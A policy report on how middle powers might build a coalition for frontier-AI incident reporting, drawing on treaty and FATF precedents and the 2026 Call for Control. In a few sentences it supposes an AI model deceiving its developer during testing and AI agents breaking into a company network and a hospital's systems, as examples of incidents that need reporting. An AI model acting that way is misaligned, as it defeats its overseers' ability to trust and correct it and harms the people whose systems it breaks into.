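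The drafters risk weakening the rule in advance to attract countries that never join. They should be flexible about where a report goes first, but not about the reporting deadline or the definition of a serious incident.

The two powers' ability to block the rule varies a good deal from one route to another:

| Route | Can they block adoption? | Can they block its effect? |
|---|---|---|
| G20 statement | Yes, either can withhold consensus | They can ignore it |
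| SC 42 reporting standard | Not alone | Yes, at home, by not requiring it |
| EU law | No | Partly, through trade pressure or limits on what their companies disclose |
| Kenyan law requiring copies of reports | No | Yes, more easily than in the EU, because Kenya's market is smaller |
| California law | China cannot; Congress can override it | The federal government could also challenge it in court |

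A federal law that displaced California's without replacing its reporting duty would remove one of the few such duties that exist, so an American coalition member should watch Congress as closely as any summit. The EU's AI Act can cover a Chinese model that Europeans download for free, but the AI Office would struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese developer with no offices or paying customers in Europe. An enforceable duty on such a developer would probably have to come from the Chinese government.

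## What have earlier coalitions achieved without the most powerful states?

Coalitions have written rules without the great powers. Canada and its partners banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997, and in 2017 a group that included Austria and Mexico secured a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The United States helped to create both the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), whose money-laundering blacklist Wheeler cites as a precedent for AI. These two changed much more behaviour outside their original membership than the landmine and nuclear treaties did.

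| | Landmine ban | Montreal Protocol | FATF | Nuclear weapons ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who started it | Campaigners, then Canada | The United States, Canada and Nordic countries | The G7 | Campaigners, then Austria, Mexico and others |
| Forum | A new series of conferences | The UN's environment programme | A new club | A conference called by the UN General Assembly |
| Size | 162 members | Every UN member | 39 members, with standards that apply far more widely | 101 signatories and members |
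| Were the main producers or financial centres inside? | Some | Yes | Yes | No |
| Role of the United States | Outside | Leader | Founding member | Outside |

### Landmines

Six non-governmental organisations began the campaign against landmines in 1992, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty*. Governments already had a convention restricting how armies could use mines, and they met in Vienna in 1995 to review it. Lawson (1997), in *Canada and the International Movement to Ban Landmines*, recalls that the review produced only small improvements, although the UN Secretary-General and hundreds of campaign groups wanted a total ban. Lawson worked on the treaty as a Canadian official, so his account is well informed but not neutral.

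Canada then invited governments and campaigners to Ottawa in October 1996. Fifty states took part in full, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Adoption of the Convention*, and others observed. They agreed to seek a ban as early as possible. Lloyd Axworthy, the Canadian foreign minister, surprised them in his closing speech by inviting everyone back in December 1997 to sign a treaty. The United States had joined the general pledge but did not want a formal deadline, according to the Wilson Center.

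None of the five permanent members of the Security Council supported the process at first. They said they preferred the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus, so any of them could have stopped a ban there. The final negotiations, in Oslo, allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority, so the United States could not block the text when other states refused the exceptions it asked for, including one for Korea.

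Campaigners organised around the deadline. In Britain and France they made the ban an election issue in 1997, and both new governments sided with Canada. By June, 107 states had joined the process, and 122 signed the treaty that December.

Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's own yearly survey, counts 94 members that have since finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all. It also lists twelve non-members that still make or acquire mines, or reserve the right to, but only four appear to be actively producing or developing them.

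The effect on non-members is harder to establish. In *Norms Without the Great Powers*, Bower argues that the treaty created a social standard strong enough to change the behaviour of countries that never joined, including the United States. The American record fits this fairly well. For more than twenty years after the treaty, the United States made no new anti-personnel mines and used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002. It also transferred none until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024 (Abramson 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). But the United States had stopped exporting mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the treaty may have helped prolong American restraint but cannot have started it.

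That restraint is now ending. In December 2025 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a memo lifting geographic limits on the use of mines. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the treaty, citing the threat from Russia, which never joined and has used mines extensively in Ukraine. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 6,929 recorded casualties in 2025 from mines and other leftover explosives. Lawson's figure for the early 1990s was as many as 25,000 a year. The older figure is an estimate, so the two are not directly comparable, but casualties probably fell a lot before their recent rise.

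States seem to have followed the norm against mines most easily when they did not badly need them. Treaty membership still made some difference to how states abandoned the norm. The five members that left the treaty had to give six months' notice and heard their decision criticised at a conference, whereas the United States, which was not a member, needed only a memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

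Anderson (2000), in *The Ottawa Convention Banning Landmines*, objects to the usual account on other grounds. Supporters saw the campaign as ordinary people making international law from below. Anderson thinks it strengthened a transnational elite at the expense of democracy, which in his view can only be local. This criticism concerns the treaty's legitimacy, so it could be true even if the treaty prevented many injuries. An AI coalition run by well-funded groups in a few rich cities would be open to the same criticism, and votes in national parliaments would answer it better than a longer list of supporting organisations.

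### Nuclear weapons

Campaigners and friendly governments later tried a similar method on nuclear weapons. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on the humanitarian effects of a nuclear explosion in 2013 and 2014. The General Assembly then called a negotiating conference that could decide by vote. The nuclear-armed states did not attend, and 122 states approved the treaty in July 2017.

Support for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) has continued to grow. The treaty entered into force in January 2021, after 50 ratifications, and now has 101 signatories and members (Parke, *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review*, 2026). That is well over a third of all states, the point after which a norm may start to spread quickly, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. In Asia, 33 of 45 states support the treaty (Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, *The status of the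 TPNW*, 2026). The region's five nuclear-armed states oppose it, as do Japan and South Korea, which rely on American nuclear protection.

The members of the nuclear weapons ban treaty held their first review conference in New York, ending on 4 December 2026. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that they adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus and agreed on a mechanism to help victims of nuclear tests, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. In the declaration, they expressed alarm that nuclear powers were modernising their arsenals and relying on them more, according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026).

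Supporters can fairly reply that forums that include the most powerful states have done no better. In May 2026 the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has five nuclear-armed members, ended after four weeks without an agreed text (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). The coalition may therefore have lost little by leaving a consensus forum, but leaving did not bring disarmament any closer.

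The treaty also lets a nuclear-armed state join later and then eliminate its weapons under the supervision of an authority that the members designate, according to the text in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). No state has done so. Making it easy for the United States and China to join an AI reporting rule later is sensible, but it will not give them a reason to join.

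Many countries that joined the landmine treaty had stockpiles to destroy, whereas those that joined the nuclear treaty had no nuclear weapons to give up. The armies of countries that gave up landmines could replace them with other weapons, including mines that a soldier sets off by hand, which the landmine treaty allows. But nuclear-armed countries generally believe nothing other than nuclear weapons would deter an attack.

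### The ozone treaty's penalty for staying out

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol required its members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and later amendments required a complete phase-out. Members have eliminated about 99% of the substances the protocol covers.

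The drafters had to deal with an obvious problem. A country that stayed out could go on making CFCs cheaply, win customers from countries that had cut back, and enjoy the same repaired ozone layer. Article 4 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol* (1987) made this less attractive in steps:

- Within a year of the treaty's start, members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members.
- They then had to draw up a list of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of those too.
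- They also had to consider banning products made with CFCs, even if the finished product contained none.
- A non-member could escape the bans if it showed with data that it was following the treaty's limits anyway.

The last rule made the penalty depend on what a country did with CFCs, so a government that disliked joining treaties could still keep its trade. The penalty alone did not persuade China and India, which joined only after members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the move away from CFCs.

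Industry also changed sides. DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had fought regulation for years. In 1986 it accepted the case for international limits, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs altogether. Its motives were probably mixed. The scientific evidence had become stronger, and American manufacturers feared strict rules at home that would not apply to competitors abroad. DuPont was also developing substitutes that cost more than CFCs, so it could sell them in large quantities only if governments restricted CFCs everywhere.

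The CFC treaty does not show what middle powers can do alone, because the United States pressed for a strong agreement against the resistance of Britain, France and Japan. It had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and its market made the treaty's trade penalties frightening. The closest equivalent for AI would be for the United States to adopt a national reporting duty first, which would give American developers a reason to want foreign rivals under the same rule. California's law may already have given them a little of that reason.

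### The bankers' list

The G7 avoided a negotiation among all the UN's members by creating FATF as a separate body. FATF has remained small (Lawfare puts its staff at 65). In 2000 it published a list of fifteen places, including Russia, Israel and several small island states, whose defences against money laundering it considered inadequate. It added eight more the following year. All 23 changed their laws, and FATF had removed them from the list by 2006. It still publishes such lists.

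*The Bankers' Blacklist* (Morse 2021) gives the usual explanation of how the list changes laws. When foreign banks pull back from a listed country, its own banks lobby their government for stricter laws because they need access to the world's financial system. A small club can therefore bring about new laws in countries that had no say in its standards.

In *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020) re-examine the statistical models that seemed to show investors fleeing listed countries, and describe the evidence for such losses as mixed. Listed governments have still usually tightened their laws. It may be enough for a finance minister to believe that foreign banks will leave. If so, the threat would take little effort to use, but it would easily lose its force if a few countries defied it and the banks stayed.

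The penalty has fallen mostly on developing countries. FATF's founders included the countries with the largest financial centres, and banks in small countries depend on banks in New York much more than the reverse.

### What carries over to frontier AI

Members of the ozone treaty and of FATF controlled something that outsiders wanted. A coalition of middle powers would instead depend on outsiders, because its members mostly buy frontier models from companies in countries outside it. If they banned American models until the United States joined, their own hospitals and firms would suffer first, and Washington might retaliate with tariffs.

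A buying condition like the hypothetical council's would penalise companies instead of countries, and any developer could avoid the penalty by reporting incidents. The ozone treaty has a similar exemption for countries that follow its rules without joining. Such an exemption suits AI better than CFCs because a developer can file a report without its government joining anything. The threat is credible only if ministries can buy a good enough model from another developer.

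Checking compliance with AI norms would be harder than it was for CFCs or mines. Few factories made CFCs, treaty members had to report production and trade, and scientists could test the air. In 2018 researchers found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell soon afterwards. The landmine treaty has no inspectors, but mines injure people in places that doctors and campaigners can visit.

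An AI incident may leave no trace that outsiders can find. A company may notice and ask questions if another company's agent breaks into its network, but probably only a few employees will know if a model deceives its developer during testing. The coalition's rule would therefore need to protect employees who tell the authorities about an unreported incident, as California's law does for some risks.

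Whether a substitute exists depends on the rule. The halt to superintelligence that Scher and colleagues propose is closer to the nuclear ban, because a government that expects superintelligence to decide its security will not see anything else as a replacement. By contrast, a developer that reports an incident can still sell its model. It gives up some secrecy, but a confidential section in the report would reduce that loss.

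Few companies make frontier AI, just as few made CFCs, so one company's change of position could matter a lot. When AI executives asked the G7 for common standards in June, they wanted to avoid different rules in every market, as DuPont had. But DuPont could also expect demand for a new product, which incident reporting does not create. A developer that already reports to California would gain modestly if its rivals had to do the same.

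Landmines cost about $3 each to produce, according to Lawson, and dozens of countries could make them, so each country that gave them up removed a source of mines. But a country without a frontier AI developer doesn't remove any source of AI incidents by making a promise.

FATF's standards contain a closer match for the sample rule than any of the treaties do. A bank that suspects a customer of money laundering must report it promptly to a public authority in its own country. The bank is protected from lawsuits for reporting in good faith, it must not warn the customer, and authorities in different countries have arrangements for sharing what they learn. AI incident reporting needs most of the same provisions.

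The coalition should also try to avoid the banking system's known problem of over-reporting. Banks can be fined for missing a suspicious payment but not for reporting an innocent one, so American institutions now file millions of reports a year, more than investigators can read closely. A handful of AI developers would file far fewer, but a vague duty to report every near miss could still overwhelm a small office. The severity scale would help, since developers could report low-level events in a monthly batch and only serious ones within 72 hours.

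### When should an agreement start to apply?

Treaty drafters can give or deny the great powers a veto through the conditions they set for entry into force. The landmine treaty needed 40 ratifications, which it reached in September 1998, and it took effect the following March, very quickly for a treaty of its kind. The nuclear ban needed 50. Under both treaties, a small island's ratification counted as much as that of the United States, so opponents could not stop the treaty from taking effect.

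The ozone treaty used a different test for taking effect. At least eleven countries or regional organisations had to ratify it, and together they had to account for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled substances. This reassured each government that most of its competitors would face the same limits before its own factories had to cut back. It also meant that countries that used hardly any CFCs could not bring the treaty into force on their own.

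Applied to AI, a share of two-thirds would have an awkward result. The table uses the figures for computing power and notable models given at the start of this report, and supposes that every other country joins:

| Condition | Could it start without the United States? | Could it start without China? |
|---|---|---|
| 40 ratifications | Yes | Yes |
| Members host two-thirds of AI supercomputing power | No, the others have about 25% | Yes, the others have about 85% |
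| Members' institutions made two-thirds of 2025's notable models | No, the others made 45% | Just, the others made 67% |

No country used anything close to two-thirds of the world's CFCs in 1986. In AI, the United States has such a large share of computing power that it could keep the agreement from taking effect under either version of the share test. The figures for computing power are rough, but only a very large error would change this.

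A share test makes sense if early members would lose business to countries that stay out, as they might under a limit on training. Reporting is a small burden on a developer, and even a few reporting countries are useful to one another, so a low count is better for the sample rule. Five ratifications might be enough, as in the Council of Europe's AI convention, provided that at least one of the five countries can penalize a frontier developer. Otherwise the agreement could take effect and produce no reports, like the invented council's rule.

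The coalition could still use a share test for the penalty. Suppose ten governments agree to buy AI only from developers that report incidents, but each fears that a developer would rather lose one small customer than accept the rule. They could start using the reporting format and exchanging information after five ratifications, but delay the buying condition until members' governments together spend €2 billion a year on AI. A country that spends €20 million could then sign on the first day without risking its access to a model, and developers would know well in advance when the buying condition would begin.

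## What leverage do middle powers have over AI developers?

Middle powers can refuse to buy from developers that don't report incidents. They also decide who may sell to their citizens, produce some of the machines and materials used to make advanced chips, and have land and electricity that developers need. Using any of this leverage has drawbacks for the country that uses it, and in a few cases it would hurt that country long before it affected a developer.

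| Lever | Main holders | How to use it for the sample rule | Main cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | The EU above all | Allow sales only by developers that report | Firms and citizens may lose a model; tariffs |
| Public procurement | Governments with large budgets | Put a reporting clause in contracts | Fewer bids, higher prices |
| Chip-making equipment and materials | The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Germany | Threaten to delay exports | Lost sales, retaliation, new competitors |
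| Data-centre sites and energy | Canada, the Nordic countries, the Gulf states | Put a reporting clause in the site agreement | Land, electricity, local opposition |
| Talent | Britain above all | Apply the duty to research done locally | Research may move away |
| Votes | Every state | Trade support for cooperation on reporting | Goodwill of the losing side |
| Diplomatic standing | States that both great powers trust | Host talks and circulate drafts | Staff time, pressure to pick a side |

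### Market access and public contracts

The EU is the largest single market among the middle powers, and a wider group would be larger. Emerson's *A ‘Middle Power Coalition’ and Why This Has Become a Global Necessity* (2026), a proposal from the think tank CEPS, puts the population of the OECD countries other than the United States at 1.6 billion, but the figures in its table add up to about 1.1 billion. Even the lower number is about three times the American population.

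A ban on sales is a clumsy way to use that market, since it would hurt local firms and hospitals and could bring American tariffs. Public contracts are easier to use because a government can set conditions as a customer without closing the market to anyone else. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), public authorities in the EU buy roughly €2 trillion of works, supplies and services a year, about 13.6% of the EU's GDP. That is 200 times the public money behind the EU's latest tender for large AI computing centres. Only a small part of this spending can be going to AI now, but it includes purchases by hospitals, railways and armies, which will presumably buy much more AI in future.

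Brookings proposes that governments commit a fixed share of their spending in areas such as telecommunications and defence, and let firms from partner countries compete for it. World Trade Organization rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, so the plan would rely partly on security exceptions. A reporting clause should be easier to defend under these rules, since an American developer can meet it as readily as a French one.

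The European Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, published in June 2026, would add criteria other than price to public purchases of cloud services and AI. Brookings doubts that the draft would change many purchasing decisions. A coalition could still try to amend it, for example by adding incident reporting to the criteria.

### Chip-making equipment and materials

Middle powers' shares of the AI supply chain look large. *Visions of Sovereign AI* (Brause and Mulani) reports that the Dutch company ASML has 100% of the market for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced kind, and that a South Korean duopoly supplies the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need in large quantities. China also depends on other countries. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) notes that Germany and South Korea purify about 69% of the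 silicon for China, although China is the largest producer of raw silicon.

The blogger guywj argues in *The Future's Not Set* that the Netherlands has nevertheless gained very little from ASML. In negotiations over export controls, having the company mostly brought more American pressure, because the United States could retaliate over security, finance or trade. American rules also cover some chip-making equipment that other countries build with American technology, so the Dutch government does not have sole control over ASML's exports.

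A threat to restrict exports can lose its value once a country carries it out. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea, and Liu recounts that South Korea responded by building up its own suppliers. Restricting equipment exports would also be a slow way to influence an AI developer, because chip factories would keep using the machines they have. ASML would lose orders well before OpenAI ran short of chips.

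Forethought, a research group, would still keep the threat available for an extreme case. It argues that allies should be willing to sell chips and equipment to China if the United States denies them the frontier AI they need for their security, though it concedes that this is far outside current politics. Brookings disagrees, warning that using these supplies as a weapon would invite a confrontation. The threat would be of little use for the sample rule, because nobody would believe that a country would disrupt the world's chip supply to obtain an incident form.

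### Sites, energy and talent

Electricity may be a better lever. According to Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), energy could plausibly be the main bottleneck for AI by 2030, and it may give middle powers more leverage than anything else they have. The Gulf states have cheap fuel, while Canada, Sweden and Finland have cool climates that reduce the energy a data centre needs.

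In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, Leicht proposed trading "compute for access". A country would host a data centre for a developer, which would promise in return to release its models there on the same terms as in the United States. He thought a country that could deliver a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years would have a good offer. He knew of no deal yet that included such a promise.

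Leicht would rather countries sign deals with AI companies than with the American government, which can bring unrelated disputes into the talks. In December 2025, Washington brought up food standards while negotiating a technology deal with Britain. A company with a data centre in Britain would also have a reason to lobby Washington if officials there wanted to cut off British customers.

The host could add incident reporting to the same contract. It would have to ask before construction starts, while the developer still wants a permit, because its control afterwards would be limited. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) notes that the chips, models and cloud services remain American or under American control even when the building is abroad. The host could still cut the power, but it would need the developer to run the model.

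Talent is a weaker lever because researchers can leave. Google bought the London company DeepMind in 2014 for about $500 million, a sale that Chatham House now regards as a major strategic loss for Britain. Google DeepMind still has its headquarters in London, so Britain could probably require it to report on the work done there. If that requirement became onerous, Google could move the most sensitive projects to California.

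### Votes and diplomatic standing

Votes put pressure on governments, but *The table Carney wants a seat at?* (Newman, 2026) argues that private firms are writing the rules of the AI era. A middle power's vote is therefore most useful as something to trade. The United States wants support for its supply-chain projects and its positions at the UN, and a friendly government could ask for American help with incident reports in exchange.

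Diplomatic standing matters more when rivals want an agreement but do not trust each other to draft it. Amir argues in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* that promoting norms is the part of AI governance that the leading countries distrust each other too much to do alone. Singapore or Switzerland could circulate a severity scale that neither the United States nor China would accept from the other.

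It may become harder for a state to stay on good terms with both. According to Brookings, Reuters reported in August 2026 on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the American statement on AI opportunity. It says a country cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. Reuters could not establish whether Washington would send it. A small agreement on incident reporting duplicates nothing in Pax Silica, but the letter's wording is vague enough to make a cautious foreign ministry hesitate.

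### Five plans for middle powers

*Davos 2026*, Carney's January speech to the World Economic Forum, has strongly influenced the current debate (Carney, 2026). He argued that a middle power that bargains alone with a great power does so "from weakness", and that middle powers end up competing to be the most accommodating. He wants a different coalition for each issue. On AI, he said Canada was cooperating with like-minded democracies so that they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers". He did not say what those democracies would ask of developers.

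Emerson tries to turn the speech into a plan. His core group is the EU and its larger members, plus Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea and Britain. The EU would be the hub because it has the most trade agreements. He suggests that the EU and the trans-Pacific trade bloc could at least discuss joint retaliation against aggressive trade policies, since the two account for over half of American trade. That could give a coalition some protection against tariffs. But AI is only one of his ten policy areas, and his discussion of it mostly compares existing laws.

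Chatham House offers individual governments a choice of four strategies:

- *Specialise* in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands does. This takes large investments and good guesses about which technology will matter.
- *Align* with one superpower, as the United Arab Emirates has done with the United States. The smaller partner gets access quickly but may have to accept the other's standards.
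- *Share* resources and bargain jointly, as EU members do. This requires trust and some way to enforce discipline.
- *Hedge* by combining suppliers from several countries, as Japan does. This is technically demanding and can make every supplier's government suspicious.

A government's choice among these affects what it can contribute to a coalition. A government that has aligned with Washington in return for early access to models will probably not risk that access over a reporting clause.

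Liu, writing for the Bennett School at Cambridge, prefers small coalitions whose members trust one another and supply different parts of the same product. For example, French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies each contribute to the light-based components of advanced AI chips. If no member can do without the others, none can easily bully them. The Bennett School's project has not yet tested this idea against real cases. The example also includes an American company, so it doesn't show that such a group could resist American pressure.

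Brookings starts from the difference in spending. American private investment in AI was near $286 billion in 2025, against a reported $12.4 billion in China, although the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed money. Five American companies were expected to spend over $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. Brookings therefore advises middle powers to pool their efforts in regulated uses such as hospitals, power grids and ports, where buyers care who controls a system and which country's laws apply. Even this would probably cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, and Brookings admits that existing European and national funds could provide only tens of billions.

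Most of these plans aim to secure a supply of AI and have much less on how developers should behave. *The AI Governance Void* (2026), from the civil society organisation GPD, comes closer to the sample rule. GPD wants a short agenda that a coalition of states could make progress on within two years, and lists standardised incident reporting among the ideas it heard at the Delhi summit.

### Leicht's case against regulating from outside

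In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), Leicht argues that middle powers should stop trying to influence how American and Chinese companies develop their models. He addresses AI safety campaigners, who had lobbied for the EU's rules and for international limits on AI. He also criticizes market access rules, because a developer that cannot afford a separate product for Europe must change how it builds its only product.

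He argues first that the approach was always marginal. He accepts that the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice is an effective tool, but expects developers to call on the American government as soon as any part of it becomes burdensome. He also doubts that the transparency it brought was worth the effort, given California's law. The UN, in his view, cannot act against a major power's wishes. He considers only one proposal honest about the pressure required. It came from the campaign groups Conjecture and ControlAI, and by his account it involves threatening to sabotage an ally's digital infrastructure. He takes this as a sign that the whole approach is unworkable.

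Conditions have also become worse for rules that reach across borders. He argues that such rules work best when mid-level officials settle them quietly and companies have built their compliance systems before politicians take an interest. The EU's data protection law benefited from these conditions, but AI is now a matter of national strategy, and he expects even a Democratic administration to resist European rules for American companies.

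He thinks the approach has become counterproductive. American campaigners for AI safety now have to answer the charge that they are importing European regulation, and loud talk of constraining the United States has led it to reject milder agreements too. Campaigners elsewhere lose influence at home when they ask their government to use its scarce leverage for the whole world's benefit.

Leicht wants middle powers to work on deployment instead. They need defences against criminals who misuse AI, and a plan for what happens if AI moves income from their workers to American companies that they cannot tax. He also fears that countries that feel threatened could start conflicts or cut off chip supplies in desperation. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers could lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Leicht adds that a country strengthened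 this way might one day influence development after all.

### Replies to Leicht

Leicht wrote before the EU's AI Office could fine anyone. The Office has since investigated OpenAI and Anthropic, which is more than he seemed to expect. But his prediction is about rules that seriously hurt a developer, and an investigation is a fairly mild burden. A large fine or an order to change a model would test the prediction properly.

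Schwab and colleagues considered his argument when they began mapping the laws of twenty middle powers, and concluded that there was too little published evidence to settle it. They accept that a middle power acting alone cannot write a treaty that binds frontier developers, but they think it can still build the systems that help such agreements operate. For the sample rule, these would include an office that receives and compares reports.

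His claim about a backlash is plausible, but he names no American bill that failed because people associated it with Europe. California and New York both passed frontier AI laws in 2025. Those states are more sympathetic to regulation than the Trump administration, so their laws are only partial evidence against his claim.

The line between development and deployment is also hard to draw for incident reporting. If an AI agent breaks into a Nairobi hospital's computer systems, the developer may be the only one who knows how, and Kenya needs that information for the defensive work Leicht recommends. Under California's law, Kenya would often not get it. Leicht's critique is much stronger against rules that would slow down training or change what a model can do.

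Leicht's own plan to trade data centres for access assumes that middle powers have some leverage over developers. He disputes how they should use it, and he is probably right that most finance ministers would put access to models well ahead of incident reports. But a government that hosts a data centre could ask for both.

The economist Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, criticizes Leicht from the other side. She thinks tying European industry to American AI companies would deepen Europe's dependence, and she mocks the belief that all economic value depends on frontier models. If she is right, Europe could do without a model for a while and so bargain harder. Gideon Rachman's Straits Times column *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) warns that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent, which would make such a stand painful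 whatever its merits.

guywj proposes an intermediate step. Leicht has estimated that a joint project to build a frontier model outside the United States would cost about $500 billion over four years, and he expects it not to happen. guywj suggests that middle powers first pool what they already control, such as Dutch lithography, Korean memory and Canadian energy, and bargain for access together. This would cost far less, and nobody has seriously tried it. He concedes that it could fail in the same way as the larger project, with the United States picking off members one by one.

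### The cost of going first

Suppose Canada and Japan are each deciding whether to stop buying AI from developers that don't report incidents. If both impose the condition, developers comply and both countries benefit. If only one does, developers can afford to lose that customer, or Washington punishes it, while the other country earns some American goodwill by staying out. In this invented example, higher numbers are better:

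| | Japan imposes the condition | Japan does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Canada imposes the condition** | Canada 3, Japan 3 | Canada −3, Japan 1 |
| **Canada does not** | Canada 1, Japan −3 | Canada 0, Japan 0 |

Canada does best if both countries impose the condition, but it gets the worst result in the table if it acts alone. With these numbers, it should impose the condition only if it thinks Japan is at least 60% likely to do the same. Japan faces the same calculation, so both may do nothing even though both want the rule.

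Washington can easily make this worse. If it offers early access to new models to whichever country stays out, and this raises the reward for staying out from 1 to 4, Canada is better off staying out whatever Japan does. Trust between them will not help. Leicht expects something like this to happen to a joint AI project, because Britain, Japan and South Korea still value their separate relationships with Washington.

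### What would change the payoffs

The coalition could reduce what a country loses by acting alone. If Canada's ministries had a contract with a second developer, or could run an open model on their own machines, Canada's loss from acting alone might fall from 3 to 1. Canada would then need only a one-in-three chance that Japan would join. A delayed start, like the €2 billion spending threshold suggested earlier, would reduce the risk even more.

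Governments can also make it harder for members to back out. In Leicht's plan for a joint frontier project, each member pays its whole share on the first day and cannot get it back. Brookings proposes giving members access to shared computing and contracts only while they keep contributing. It contrasts the aircraft maker Airbus, which had binding orders and a company responsible for delivery, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards and never produced a rival to the American providers. A reporting coalition needs much less money than either, but its members should put the condition into signed contracts, not only a declaration.

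In a larger group, a country could stay out and still benefit from the reports that others obtained. To discourage this, the coalition could share detailed reports only with members. It should still send urgent warnings to everyone, since letting a hospital be harmed because its government hadn't signed would be indefensible and would damage the coalition's reputation.

The choice of rule probably matters most. A developer might give up a government customer to avoid handing over its model for months of testing, but it has little reason to do so over a form it already has to complete for California or the EU. For the sample rule, the −3 in the table is therefore probably too pessimistic, unless the United States decides to punish the first country to act in order to deter others. A coalition could reduce that risk by recruiting a country whose factories or minerals the United States urgently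 needs, and by having several members announce the condition on the same day.

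## How far did the coalition of autumn 2026 get?

In September 2026 a group of governments jointly announced a list of demands about frontier AI, but did not make them a condition of buying it. Seven weeks later France published a declaration on much the same subjects. Ten AI companies signed it, but few of the governments from September did. Comparing the two texts clause by clause suggests what a coalition gains and gives up when developers join it.

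### The Call for Control

The Call began when Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, phoned other leaders. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reports that he was in close contact with colleagues abroad by mid-September. A week earlier, Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, had publicly warned about the speed of AI development. Støre said that if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, the government would have stepped in.

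On 21 September he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal for better control of AI, as Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026), in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, reported that afternoon. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
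2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. It would be able to set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

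The leaders addressed the first demand to companies, so a developer could meet the call for "mandatory" tests by requiring them in its own protocol. The leaders did not promise to pass laws requiring the tests, and they set no deadline for any of the three demands, so a government could sign the Call without changing any domestic law or policy.

*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) reports 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch. Finland's president and prime minister signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among them.

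The list was fairly broad for a text that came together so quickly. Just over half of the 20 countries were European, and the others included Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. No Latin American country was on the list. Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU had joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group, only three months before, so membership evidently did not stop a government from asking for an international AI institution.

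### The Paris meeting

Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported on 6 November that President Emmanuel Macron had invited practitioners, researchers and industry figures to a meeting on AI safety on 9 November. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), about 50 people took part in Paris or by video, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Microsoft's president and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

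The resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security lists the Call for Control, the Seoul commitments and the Security Council's September meeting among the efforts it builds on. It was open to further signatures, and the published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states, ten companies and four civil society bodies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next morning, names nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI and does not list civil society bodies.

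Nine is probably the better figure for states, because the Dutch list is newer and the Canadian list, according to its page, was still changing. Britain's account of the meeting, 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), doesn't mention a signature, but it came out more than two hours before the French government published the declaration, so Britain may have signed afterwards.

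| | Governments |
|---|---|
| Signed both texts | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway |
| Signed only the Call for Control (launch list) | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates; the European Commission |
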